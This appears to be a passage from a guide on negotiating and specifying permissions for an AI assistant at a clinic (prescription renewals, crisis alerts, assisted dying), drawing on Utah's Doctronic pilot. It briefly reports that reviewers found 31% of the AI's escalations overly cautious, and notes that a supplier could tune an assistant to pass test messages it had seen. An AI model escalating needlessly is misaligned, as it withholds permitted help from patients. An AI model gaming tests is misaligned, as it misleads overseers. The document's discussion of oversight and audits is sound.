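Take all the versions of a rule that someone might propose. Each party has a set of versions that it can live with, which may be much larger than the set it would choose. Some versions are infeasible because nobody could build them, pay for them or carry them out lawfully. An accommodation exists if at least one feasible version is in every party's set. If the parties' sets are A₁, A₂ and A₃, and F is the set of feasible versions, the condition is:

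A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ∩ F ≠ ∅

Consensus is much more demanding, because every party would have to rank the same version first.

Suppose the clinic's parties all accept the doctors' list and checks on the next working day, and disagree only about what share of renewals a doctor should check. The doctors can accept 20% or more. The patients' group can accept 5% or more, because its members want to know that somebody is checking, and the checks don't delay anyone's tablets. The manager can accept 50% or less. The disability-rights group has no settled view on renewals, so it does not narrow the range. The clinic can therefore choose any share from 20% to 50%, if it can find the time for the checks.

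To compare the effects of each share, suppose 400 renewals a week qualify, each check takes three minutes, and one renewal in 100 is a mistake. There would be 16 mistakes in four weeks, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁶, where *s* is the share checked.

| Share checked | Doctors' time per week | Chance of finding at least one mistake in four weeks | Who cannot live with it |
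| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 hour | 56% | Doctors |
| 10% | 2 hours | 81% | Doctors |
| 20% | 4 hours | 97% | Nobody |
| 50% | 10 hours | Over 99% | Nobody |
| 100% | 20 hours | 100% | Manager |

These figures assume that a doctor who checks a mistaken renewal always recognises the mistake, which is optimistic given how often Utah's reviewers disagreed. They still suggest a reason for the doctors' limit, since by checking 20% of renewals the doctors would almost certainly learn within a month that something was wrong with the rules. But about 13 of the 16 mistakes would still go unchecked, so random checks mainly test the rules and do little for individual patients who have received the wrong tablets.

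Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune (2026) that the company would sample 10% of renewals once doctors had reviewed the first batch. The clinic's doctors could not accept 10% from the first day, but they might accept it for one group of drugs after 250 renewals without a serious mistake. Utah changed its rule in this direction. The pilot could originally move to its next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. Letting a rule vary by drug or over time gives the parties more versions to consider, and so more chances to find one that suits them all.

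The parties' stated limits are less fixed and less honest than the overlap model suggests. A manager who would accept 80% has a good reason to say 50%. A patient may say she can accept a rule because she is afraid of her doctor. Limits also move during a debate, and that is partly the purpose of the debate. Checkland and Poulter advise exploring possible changes and seeing how people react, rather than discussing accommodation directly. So instead of asking the doctors for their minimum, the practitioner might ask what their week would be like if they checked one renewal in five. The doctors will usually give a reason with their answer, and the clinic will need that reason when it writes the rule down.

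If the doctors had insisted on 60%, no share would have suited everyone. The parties may well face that situation over assisted dying, which needs a different approach.

### Facts and values in the dispute over alerts

Sir Geoffrey Vickers was a lawyer and a member of the National Coal Board who took up systems thinking in retirement, and Checkland draws heavily on his work. Vickers distinguished judgements of fact, about what is the case, from judgements of value, about whether it is acceptable. People in an argument usually make both at once. The practitioner can separate them by asking which part of a remark the clinic could check:

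| Remark | What evidence could settle | What it could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Help comes too late at night." | How long flagged messages wait | How long is too long |
| "It will report people who are fine." | How often the assistant flags someone who is safe | How many false alarms are worth one rescue |
| "People will stop confiding in it." | Whether patients write less about distress after a change | Whether their trust matters more than reaching someone tonight |
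| "The alert could go to the wrong person." | How many patients would not want their next of kin contacted | Whether the clinic may take that risk without asking |

Some of this evidence is easier to get than the rest. The clinic could measure waiting times in an afternoon. It could also have independent clinicians read a sample of old conversations and compare their judgements with the assistant's flags. Lost trust is harder to measure, because the clinic has no record of a patient deciding not to write.

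Suppose the clinic has 10,000 conversations a year, and in 20 of them the patient is in serious danger. If the assistant recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 118 alerts, of which only 18 are correct. Many people would not expect so many false alerts from a test that sounds so accurate, and some might change their minds. Others would accept every figure and still disagree, because one person thinks 100 breaches of confidence are acceptable in order to reach 18 people in danger and another does not. More data about the assistant will not settle that disagreement, and the participants can stop accusing each other of ignoring the evidence.

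Facts and values are not always easy to separate. Utah's reviewing physicians judged that 31% of the AI's clinical escalations, the cases it passed to a human, were "overly cautious", but how much caution is too much depends on how one weighs a delay against a harm. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond by tuning the system to approve more renewals. The state's policy office, however, requires companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly. The clinic's supplier could adjust the alerts in a similar way, and the patients' group would want to discuss it first.

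Once the participants have separated the two kinds of disagreement, they can look for a version that depends less on resolving the disagreement about values. The table of questions led to two proposed changes. Patients could choose in advance whom the assistant may contact, and a nurse on call could read flagged messages at night. The assistant would then never contact a relative the patient had not chosen. If a patient in danger had chosen nobody, the nurse would decide whether to break confidentiality, under the law that already applies to the clinic's staff.

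Members who want alerts would get help at night, but it would come through a person, perhaps some minutes later. Members who fear being reported would have to accept that a nurse may read what they wrote. The woman who is afraid of her husband would be safer than under an automatic alert to her next of kin. The manager would have to pay for the nurse, perhaps by sharing one with neighbouring clinics, and the version is not feasible if the manager cannot do so.

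Utah has a related agreement with the developer of a wellness app for teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must have a protocol for escalating severe cases to "trusted adults". Teenagers differ from the clinic's adult patients in legal status and in what they can decide for themselves, but the question of who chooses the trusted person is the same.

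### How the debate can fail

People who know a situation well tend to model what already happens. Checkland and Poulter describe a distribution manager who found it harder than the outside practitioners did to build a model from a root definition, because he kept modelling how his own department worked. They call the result "comparing X with X". One sign of it is that almost every answer to "Does it happen now?" in the question table is yes. The remedy is to return to the definition and remove any activity that nobody can trace to it. Students straight from school also struggle to build models, but because they know so little about how organisations work. A doctor and a patient might build a better model together than either would alone.

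Filling in the table can become drudgery. The clinic has five root definitions, including the two from the patients' group. With ten activities in each model and four questions about each activity, the table has 200 cells. A group that gives every cell equal time will be exhausted before it reaches anything important. Checkland and Poulter recommend glancing over most of the table and stopping where people become interested or upset. If nobody does, the group needs more provocative root definitions.

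The participants may also agree too soon. All four parties could accept at the first meeting that the assistant should act "with appropriate clinical oversight", although the doctors mean a signature on every prescription and the manager means only a sample. In Utah, the state and the company signed a far more precise agreement, but the medical board says it heard of the programme only after the launch. Its view of what a renewal is was therefore not debated beforehand, and emerged in a demand for suspension. Before accepting any agreement, the clinic's practitioner should ask each party what it is giving up. If the parties feel strongly about the subject and none has given anything up, they have probably agreed only on the words.

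## Writing the outcome as a permission specification

The clinic's parties can accept a version of automatic renewals and a version of alerts, but an engineer could not yet build either one. Nobody can deduce the missing rules from the activity models, which are only tools for debate. "Have a doctor review each prescription" follows from the doctors' definition, but letting the assistant renew without a review follows just as well from the manager's. The parties therefore have to decide which activities the clinic will really carry out.

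The models are also too imprecise to build from. Bustard points out in *Progress Towards RACE* that readers have to work out what each activity means from its name, and that the arrows show only that two activities are related. Checkland meant the arrows to show logical dependencies, not the order in which activities happen. An engineer who read the doctors' model as a flow chart would require the doctors to agree again, before every prescription, on what makes a prescription unsuitable.

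Gregory (1993), in *A Logical Analysis of Soft Systems Modelling*, calls the underlying difficulty "real world mapping", meaning the problem of how people can use something they have made up to learn about things they have not made up. Since the 1980s, several researchers have tried to turn SSM's models into a specification. Their methods differ considerably in how they treat people who disagree.

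### Wilson's single model

In Brian Wilson's version of SSM, the analyst writes root definitions covering a whole organisation's core work, support services, links with the outside world, and planning and control, then combines them into one "enterprise model". A partial healthcare example in the IfSE guide has nine definitions, including one for treating specific conditions and one for matching staff to the work. An enterprise model typically has 200 to 300 activities. The analyst works out what information each activity needs, and therefore what the organisation's software should supply. Wilson's book on model building (2001) explains how to assemble a "consensus primary task model" in this way, and includes a single activity model for the British Army.

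A model of that size is useful for finding work that nobody has been assigned. At the clinic, that work would probably include keeping the list of permitted drugs current and answering the pharmacist's queries. But building the model would take far more effort than three permissions justify.

Dissenting worldviews mostly disappear before anyone starts writing the specification. According to the guide, the analyst usually gets "some sort of 'buy-in'" to the definitions from selected stakeholders, so a view remains only if the analyst selects it and the others can accept the wording. One healthcare definition describes matching provision to the population's needs. The clinic manager and the disability-rights group could both accept that, because it leaves open whose needs come first.

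Gregory objects that Wilson treats the consensus model as impossible to correct. In one example, Wilson starts with ideas about a warehouse and follows fixed steps to a computer system that controls its stock, but none of the steps could show that the ideas were factually wrong. Gregory concedes that building the model may still make designers more aware of the setting in which people will use their software.

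### Use cases and scenarios

Bustard and his collaborators at the University of Ulster wanted a better way to find out what a piece of software should do. They listed eight requirements for such a method, judged that SSM met two fully and one in part, and looked for techniques to add to it. In one technique, the analyst lists the people, documents and computers with which each activity exchanges information. Turning these lists into the dataflow diagrams that programmers use is largely mechanical. The group was also working on translating activity models into LOTOS, a formal language that lets a computer work out every order in which events could happen. A client could then watch a simulation and notice, for instance, that a renewal can reach the pharmacy before the patient has answered any questions.

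Other work connects SSM to use cases, which describe, step by step, how somebody gets something done with a piece of software. *Linking soft systems and use-case modelling through scenarios* (2000) proposes using short stories of what happens to link the two techniques. SSM starts from what an organisation must do to meet its goals, and use cases start more from what users need, so each can expose omissions in the other. Wade (2004), in *An Approach to Integrating Soft Systems Methodology and Object Oriented Software Development*, also recommends combining SSM with software diagrams, after a project on his own school's intranet. He argues that people using the diagrams alone are tempted to make design decisions before they have agreed what to improve, while SSM alone lacks the detail programmers need.

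A scenario would help the clinic. Suppose a patient asks for her blood-pressure tablets at eleven at night and mentions that she has been dizzy. The manager might end the scenario with the tablets ready in the morning, while the doctors might end it with a phone call. They cannot finish it until they decide what the assistant does about the dizziness.

Bustard's method combines the separate models into one consensus model, as Wilson's does. Bustard acknowledges that opinions will often differ and that "some means of resolving conflict is also required", but SSM as he uses it does not supply one. Use cases are also weak in disputes like the clinic's because they describe people who use the software, which leaves out a relative who receives an alert at night or a campaigning group.

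### Turning models into logic

Gregory's own solution is to treat building a model as creating a language. He takes this from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared a language to a game whose players agree on the rules. When the clinic's parties settle what they will call a "routine" renewal, they are making a definition rather than discovering a fact about renewals, and the definition is true because they have agreed to it. Whether routine renewals are safe is a question of fact that their agreement doesn't settle.

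Gregory's method has six stages. People build SSM models, turn them into a set of definitions, add what they believe about the world, write the result in modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility), convert it into a computer program, and let the program test the beliefs against facts. In simplified form, the manager's view of renewals would become two statements:

- L: for every prescription *x*, Routine(*x*) ↔ OnList(*x*) ∧ RecentlyReviewed(*x*) ∧ NoChangeInHealth(*x*)
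- M: for every prescription *x*, Routine(*x*) → Suitable(*x*)

L marks a definition, which the program never drops. M marks a hypothesis, which the program drops if somebody records a routine prescription that turned out to be unsuitable. This improves on Wilson because the clinic can now find out if the manager is wrong to believe that written rules will pick out the right prescriptions.

It is too strict for the clinic, though, because a single bad renewal would refute the hypothesis. The doctors' own renewals would not pass that test either. The clinic needs a rule for how many mistakes to allow.

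Others have found the method demanding. A researcher who applied it to machinery purchases at twelve companies had to simplify the models and leave out the modal logic. The method has, however, produced a working system for managing diabetes patients at a hospital.

The method can preserve a disagreement about facts as two competing hypotheses, but not a disagreement about definitions, because people who reject a definition are no longer using the term in the same way. If the doctors define a review as a doctor's judgement and the manager defines it as a check against rules, somebody has to choose one meaning before the program can run. Gregory thinks that every use of SSM builds a consensus model, which is hard to reconcile with Checkland's insistence on accommodation.

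### Mapping CATWOE to an engineering language

The most recent attempt, *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2* (Harrison, Carlin and colleagues, 2026), keeps more of the original views. It maps each element of the CATWOE checklist to an element of SysML v2, a language engineers use to describe systems in text and diagrams. The first two columns below show this mapping, and the third applies it to the manager's definition of renewals.

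| CATWOE element | SysML v2 element | At the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Individual as stakeholder | A patient waiting to see a doctor |
| Actor | Individual as actor | The doctor who approves the rules |
| Transformation | Use case | Make a due prescription ready |
| Worldview | Viewpoint, with a rationale | "Written rules will pick out the renewals that need a doctor" |
| Owner | Individual as stakeholder | The manager |
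| Environmental constraints | Requirements with a constraint | "Prescribe within the law" |

A requirement in SysML v2 can hold both a sentence and a formula that a computer can evaluate. In the case study, a new employee needs a software licence. One requirement is that new hires get access to a tool only when a licence is available, and the model calculates whether one is available by comparing the number of licences with the number in use. An engineer can trace this requirement back to the person whose concern it meets.

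The evidence so far is slight. The case study draws on part of one interview with one manager, about a process that nobody disputed. Harrison and colleagues did not model the monitoring and control activities in detail. They say that validation with a variety of stakeholders "remains as future work", and recommend a study in which people with different levels of experience try the method. They still conclude that the context "is no longer ambiguous", which is more than one interview can support.

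Because a model can contain several viewpoints, a dissenting worldview could have its own entry and rationale. But the rationale is a comment, and only the requirements affect what engineers build. The mapping also takes the worldview from the owner's perspective and treats the customer as a beneficiary, so it has no obvious place for a victim. The woman whose violent husband is her next of kin would appear only if somebody thought to add her as a stakeholder.

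All of these methods are more useful after the parties have made a decision than before. Even if the clinic writes its rules by hand, it can still borrow from these methods by using a scenario to find missing steps, separating definitions from beliefs as Gregory does, and attaching a reason to every clause.

### Permission 1: renewing prescriptions

The parties had agreed that the doctors would control a list of drugs and check a share of the renewals afterwards. They could accept any share from 20% to 50%, and settled on 30%. With 400 renewals a week and three minutes a check, that takes about six hours of doctors' time a week.

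| Clause | Rule | Who asked for it, and why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 Action | The assistant may renew an existing prescription at the same dose and for the same period. It may not start, stop or change a treatment. | Doctors: a change is a new clinical decision. |
| 1.2 Persons | Adults registered at the clinic who have agreed to automatic renewal. They may ask for a doctor at any time. | Patients' group: patients should decide how the clinic treats them. |
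| 1.3 Conditions | The drug is on the doctors' dated list. A doctor has reviewed the treatment in the past 12 months. The patient has answered "no" to questions about side effects, new medicines and changes in health. In every other case the assistant passes the request to a doctor. | Doctors: patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment. |
| 1.4 First stage | A doctor approves each of the first 100 renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. | Doctors: to find faults in the set-up before any patient is affected. |
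| 1.5 Second stage | A doctor checks 30% of renewals within one working day. The records software chooses them at random. | Doctors wanted at least 20%, and the manager at most 50%. |
| 1.6 Return | If 3 or more renewals in a batch of 100 checked are wrong, the clinic goes back to the first stage for the next 100. Batches do not overlap. One renewal that could have caused serious harm has the same effect. | Doctors: they would not accept sampling without an automatic way back. |
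| 1.7 Meaning of "wrong" | Two doctors, who judge separately, would not have issued the renewal. | Manager: one cautious doctor should not be able to end the second stage. |
| 1.8 Withdrawal | Any doctor or the manager may suspend the permission at once. Restarting it takes the agreement of the manager and a majority of the doctors. | Both had claimed to own renewals. |

Clause 1.6 matters most to patients, and the parties can work out in advance how it would behave. If each checked renewal has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least 3 wrong ones in a batch of 100 is:

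1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ − 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ − 4,950*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁸

The terms after the 1 are the chances of finding none, exactly one and exactly two. (There are 4,950 ways to pick two renewals out of 100.) At a true error rate of 1% they come to 36.6%, 37.0% and 18.5%, so the rule sends the clinic back to full approval after about 8% of batches. At 5% they come to only 0.6%, 3.1% and 8.1%, so it does so after about 88%. The doctors might ask why the limit is 3 rather than 2 or 4:

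| True error rate | Return at 2 or more | Return at 3 or more | Return at 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| 3% | 81% | 58% | 35% |
| 5% | 96% | 88% | 74% |

The clinic would complete about 62 batches a year, so even if the assistant kept to a 1% error rate, an 8% chance per batch would mean about five unnecessary returns to full approval each year. After each one, a doctor would spend about five hours on the next 100 renewals instead of an hour and a half, which adds up to some 17 extra hours a year. Overlooking an error rate of 5% would be much worse than spending those hours, so 3 seems a reasonable limit.

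The result depends heavily on the meaning of "wrong". Utah's early failure rate was 9% if one physician's doubt was enough to count as a failure, and 3% if two physicians had to doubt. If the clinic's assistant performed the same way and one doctor's doubt were enough, over 99% of batches would trigger a return, and the assistant would rarely renew anything alone. If two doctors had to doubt, 58% of batches would trigger a return. The manager and the doctors could therefore agree on every number in clause 1.6 but have very different permissions in mind, because they define "wrong" differently.

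The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every mistake. If they notice only half, an assistant with a 5% error rate appears to have a 2.5% rate, and the chance of a return falls from 88% to 46%. The first stage is also weaker than it looks. At 400 renewals a week it would last less than two days, and an assistant with a 5% error rate has a 12% chance of getting through it with fewer than three mistakes.

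### Permission 2: alerting someone

For alerts, the parties had agreed that a nurse on call would read flagged messages at night and that the assistant would contact only people the patient had chosen. The practitioner's first draft read, "If a patient is at risk, the assistant alerts the nurse on call and the patient's chosen contact."

Everyone accepted this immediately, which was a bad sign, because the phrase "at risk" left an old dispute in the patients' group unresolved. Members who want alerts took it to include anyone who sounds hopeless, while members who fear being reported took it to mean someone about to die.

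The earlier example assumed 10,000 conversations a year, 20 of them with patients in serious danger. With invented but plausible figures for a narrower and a broader reading, the results might be:

| Reading of "at risk" | Patients in danger whom the assistant flags | False alerts | All alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow: 60% of dangerous conversations, 0.1% of others | 12 of 20 | 10 | 22 |
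| Earlier example: 90% and 1% | 18 of 20 | 100 | 118 |
| Broad: 95% and 5% | 19 of 20 | 499 | 518 |

The same sentence permits 22 alerts or 518, depending on the setting. An engineer at the supplier would have to choose that setting, and would unknowingly settle the argument by doing so.

The parties therefore replaced "at risk" with things that a patient might write:

| Clause | Rule | Who asked for it, and why |
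| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 Action | The assistant sends the conversation to the nurse on call. It also asks the patient's chosen contact to get in touch with the patient, without revealing what the patient wrote. | Members who want alerts: help should come at night. |
| 2.2 Persons | Any adult patient. The assistant contacts only a person whom the patient has named, and the patient may change or remove that name in private. | Members who fear being reported: the clinic should not choose for them. |
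| 2.3 Conditions | The patient writes that they intend to end their life, have taken an overdose, have a symptom on the doctors' emergency list, or that someone is hurting or threatening them. In the last case, the assistant contacts only the nurse. | Adviser on domestic violence: the chosen contact may be the person making the threats. |
| 2.4 Less clear cases | If a patient sounds distressed but writes none of these things, the assistant offers to fetch the nurse. It sends nothing unless the patient accepts. | A compromise between the two halves of the patients' group. |
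| 2.5 Oversight | The nurse reads each conversation within ten minutes and decides whether to break confidentiality further, under the law that binds the clinic's staff. | Doctors: a person should make that decision. |
| 2.6 Withdrawal | The patients' group or the manager may suspend messages to contacts. The manager may suspend referrals to the nurse only if other staff read flagged messages at night. | Both halves of the patients' group: neither wants messages to wait in a tray until morning. |

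Clause 2.4 contains the main concession. Some patients in danger will hide it and refuse the nurse, and under this rule nobody will come. The members who wanted a broader rule have accepted this, though they may well be right that someone will die as a result. The specification should record their objection beside the clause so that later readers do not mistake their acceptance for agreement.

### Applying the three tests

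Two people who were not at the meetings should reach the same answers from the rules, and the simplest way to check is to give them old cases. Most of permission 1 should pass this test, because a drug is either on the list or not. An early draft of clause 1.6 referred to "any 100 checked", which one engineer could read as separate batches and another as the latest 100 at any moment. The second reading would trigger more returns, because three mistakes split across two batches would then count together. The clause now states that batches do not overlap.

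For permission 2, two nurses could each read the same 50 messages. Their overall agreement can be misleading when most messages are harmless. If each nurse flags two messages with no overlap, they still agree on 46 of the 50, or 92%, but they don't agree on any patient who needs help. The clinic should look only at the messages that at least one nurse flagged, and rewrite clause 2.3 if the nurses often disagree on those.

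Compliance with permission 1 is fairly easy to check. An auditor can compare the renewals with the drug list, count the checks, and see whether the clinic returned to full approval on the right day. Permission 2 is much harder, because the assistant does not flag a message when it fails to recognise the danger. In the earlier example it misses two patients among about 9,900 unflagged conversations. An auditor who read 500 of those at random would intrude on hundreds of private conversations for only a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. It would be better to have independent clinicians write 100 test messages and count how many the assistant flags. The supplier should not see them beforehand, or it could adjust the assistant to pass.

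The last column of each table lets readers trace the reasons. If a new manager wants to reduce the checks to 10%, they can see that this would break a limit the doctors set, and can ask the doctors whether a year of good results has changed their minds. The column is less informative about the first 100 renewals. The doctors wanted to catch faults in the set-up, but that would justify 50 or 200 equally well, so the column should record that 100 was chosen as a round number.

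### Utah's staged oversight

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic loosens oversight in stages, as permission 1 does. It also lists what to measure at each stage: how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce calls each such agreement "a controlled test", but this one gives no figure for any of these measures at which the company must go back to stricter review.

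If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The office also says it may require changes if it observes risks. Discretion lets officials respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, while a fixed trigger responds only to what it counts. But officials may hesitate to tighten a pilot that the state has publicly supported. The clinic's rule combines a fixed trigger with discretion, since a count triggers an automatic return and any doctor can suspend the permission without waiting for the count.

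Utah has a better way of grading mistakes than the clinic does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases where its system and its clinicians disagreed, and that by the third month all reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Clause 1.6 counts a renewal that is a week early the same as one that could put a patient in hospital, unless the doctors judge the second serious enough to trigger a return by itself. A graded scale would help them make that judgement consistently.

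The agreement addresses the position of the doctor who is responsible for renewals she never sees. The state's licensing division promises not to act against a provider merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided that she does not deal directly with the patient. A clinic cannot make such a promise, so its doctors would need to know how their regulator and their insurer would treat them before permission 1 could begin.

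The agreement is weaker on reasons. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of it, argues for automatic renewals because all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and because repeat prescriptions take up doctors' and pharmacists' time. It includes no opposing case. The company agreed to share its performance results with the state medical board, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board wanted a say before the programme started. The agreement also has a standard legal clause under which the written text replaces any earlier understanding between the parties. Lawyers have good reasons for such clauses, but under this one a concern raised in a meeting has no effect unless it was written into the agreement.

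Utah went further in October 2026, when it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

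A one-word difference between the two agreements raises a problem similar to the one with "at risk". The Doctronic agreement confirms that people can still seek legal remedies if the AI has "harmed" them. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla, the equivalent assurance covers people who are "physically harmed". The first wording clearly covers a patient whose private messages leaked, but the second may not.

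Critics object to staged oversight itself. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, wrote to the state in May that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Review under permission 1 is also episodic, since 70% of renewals in the second stage never reach a doctor. The clinic can reply that doctors always check at least 30% of renewals and that this share rises again after mistakes. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks every renewal is a clinical decision, a view the clinic's doctors still held when they accepted the rule.

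### Defaults, exceptions and reasons in AI companies' rules

AI companies also write specifications for models that millions of people use. If the clinic's supplier built the assistant on one of those models, the clinic's rules have to fit within the AI company's.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives each instruction a level of authority that determines who may make an exception, a detail people often leave out of rules. Nobody outside the company can override the rules at the top. Below them are rules that a business using the model can change, defaults that an individual user can change, and guidelines that the model may set aside when the context calls for it. Many sections also include an explanation and sample conversations with better and worse replies.

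Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on reasons. It lists a few things that Anthropic's model Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. For most other matters, Anthropic explains what it cares about and why, and asks Claude to use judgement. Businesses can adjust many of Claude's defaults and let their users adjust some, but they cannot turn Claude against those users. Claude should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever a business instructs. A clinic using Claude could therefore add a nurse to permission 2, but not tell the assistant to stop giving patients the emergency number.

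Fixed prohibitions and worked examples help two readers reach the same answer, while an appeal to judgement makes this less likely but handles unanticipated cases better. Both companies give reasons, but these are mostly their own, and a reader usually cannot find out who outside the company asked for a provision or opposed it.

Neither document is a permission in the clinic's sense, because a company writing for every possible deployment can't say which doctor checks a renewal or by when. The clinic could still borrow the idea of levels. A patient may opt out of automatic renewals, and the doctors may shorten the drug list on their own, but no one at the clinic may let the assistant raise a dose unless all the parties meet again.

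### Access controls and instructions

A written rule can be applied to an AI system as an access control or as an instruction. With an access control, other software prevents the action. If the prescribing software accepts only listed drugs from the assistant's account, the assistant can't renew morphine, however persuasive the patient is. With an instruction, the model is trained or prompted not to take the action but still can. It might follow the instruction thousands of times, then interpret one message differently and take the forbidden action.

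Training that changes how a model behaves in one kind of situation often carries over poorly to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the constitution, which explains the reasons for its rules, carried over better. This somewhat supports giving the assistant the reasons in the last column as well as the rules, but the clinic would put them in a prompt rather than train a model on them, so the effect may not be the same.

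For the clinic, this means that an assistant that handles the supplier's sample messages well may not handle a frightened patient's message at night. The clinic should use access controls wherever it can and know which clauses are left:

| Clause | What enforces it |
| --- | --- |
| Listed drugs only, at the same dose (1.1, 1.3) | The prescribing software rejects anything else from the assistant's account. |
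| Random checks and return to full approval (1.5, 1.6) | The records software picks the sample, counts mistakes and holds back renewals when the limit is reached. |
| No contact with anyone the patient has not chosen (2.2) | The messaging software can reach only the nurse and the contact the patient entered. |
| Changes in health go to a doctor (1.3) | Partly the assistant's reading of what the patient writes |
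| Recognising danger (2.3, 2.4) | The assistant's reading of what the patient writes |

Utah's pilot also uses both. An outside team that tested Doctronic's system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, but the state reports "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances without authority. The company also has a language model review every conversation. This is a useful extra check, but the reviewer is also a model following instructions, so it may miss the same things as the first model.

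The clinic can convert part of one remaining clause into an access control. It can give the patient a short yes-or-no form about side effects and have the prescribing software block the renewal unless every answer is "no". The patient who has been dizzy would then reach a doctor if she answers "yes", even if the assistant overlooks what she wrote. A form would not reliably detect danger, because people in danger do not always say so when asked. The clinic depends on the assistant's reading for clauses 2.3 and 2.4, so it should run the 100 invented messages again after every update, before the new version talks to patients.

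## What to do when no version of a rule is acceptable to everyone

The clinic now has rules for renewals and alerts, but none for the third permission, which would let the assistant help a patient prepare an assisted-dying request. The patients' group had no position on this when it signed its root definition. It has since consulted its members, some of whom are dying, and they want the assistant to do whatever a capable relative would. The disability-rights group wants the assistant to have no part in these requests.

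The practitioner writes down four versions of the rule, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Version | What the assistant does when a patient raises assisted dying |
| --- | --- |
| No help | Tells the patient to speak to a doctor, as it does now |
| Booking | Also books an appointment with a doctor within two working days |
| Explanation | Also answers questions about the law and the procedure |
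| Full help | Also collects the medical records and drafts the request for the patient to sign |

The doctors and the manager could live with any of these versions, as long as a doctor still assesses every request. The disability-rights group accepts only the first version and the patients' group only the last, so in the overlap model their sets share no version.

Inventing new versions of the rule gave the parties more room to agree on renewals, so the practitioner tries a new version here. A nurse could draft the request after asking whether the patient has enough care at home. The disability-rights group could accept this, but the patients' group could not, because its members do not want to justify themselves to a nurse before anyone writes down their request.

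### Telling a conflict of values from other disputes

People can seem to hold opposed values when they really disagree about facts, how much risk to take, or what a word means. Those disputes are easier to deal with, so the practitioner should look for them before giving up on an accommodation.

To find out whether the dispute is about facts, the practitioner asks each group to suppose that the other is right about everything the clinic could measure. Neither group changes its position. The disability-rights group supposes that the assistant never influences anyone and that the number of requests stays the same. It still objects, because some of its members wait eight months for a care worker and it thinks a clinic should not make it easier to ask to die while they wait. The patients' group supposes that the queue for care is as long as the other group says. It still wants full help, because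 a person with six weeks to live cannot wait for the queue to shorten.

An objection about risk should weaken as the risk falls. The practitioner tests this by offering safeguards, such as a trial with ten patients or a second doctor for every request. The clinic's doctors accepted sampling for renewals once mistakes would trigger a return to full approval. The disability-rights group objects to a trial with ten patients as strongly as to one with a thousand, which suggests that its objection is not about risk.

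The word "help" might also be causing trouble. To check, the practitioner drops it and asks both groups what the assistant should do in particular cases:

| Case | Disability-rights group | Patients' group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patient asks whether assisted dying is lawful here. | Tell her to ask a doctor. | Answer her. |
| A patient who cannot hold a pen wants to dictate a request. | Decline. | Write it down. |
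| A patient says he wants to die because he has waited eight months for a care worker. | Tell staff about the missing care. | Tell staff about the missing care, and help with the request if he still wants to make it. |

The two groups would still disagree about the dictated request however the rule was worded. But both want staff to hear about the missing care, though neither had noticed that the other wanted this too. They agree on a clause under which the assistant, if the patient consents, reports the problem to a member of staff, who phones within two working days. Like the striking miners who kept the pumps running, they have reached an accommodation on one part of a dispute and left the rest open.

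*Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (May, 2005) distinguishes moral correction from moral compromise. People make a moral correction when evidence or argument persuades them that their position was mistaken. If they still think their position was better but accept something they consider worse because other people disagree, they make a moral compromise. The practitioner's questions give the groups a chance to correct their positions before compromise becomes the only option left.

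The checks can be wrong, since people are bad at predicting what would change their minds. A group may also deny that any evidence could persuade it, for fear of weakening its bargaining position.

### How the fallback changes what people accept

The fallback is what happens to the disputed permission if the parties reach no agreement. A party can usually live with any version of the rule that it likes at least as much as the fallback, so a party that would fare badly without an agreement will accept more versions.

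Suppose the two groups score the four versions from 0 to 10:

| | No help | Booking | Explanation | Full help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disability-rights group | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Patients' group | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Nobody has yet said what the fallback is. If the talks fail, the manager will presumably choose between no help and full help, and each group is 90% sure of winning. The disability-rights group has contacts in the press, and the patients' group has heard that the supplier's next update will include full help. Each group's expected score without an agreement is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so each accepts only its favourite version. The manager could change what they accept by announcing a fallback:

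| If the talks fail | Disability-rights group accepts | Patients' group accepts | Both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group is 90% sure that the manager will side with it | No help | Full help | Nothing |
| The assistant stays as it is | No help | Any version | No help |
| The clinic switches on full help | Any version | Full help | Full help |
| An outside body picks no help or full help, with equal chances | No help, booking or explanation | Booking, explanation or full help | Booking or explanation |

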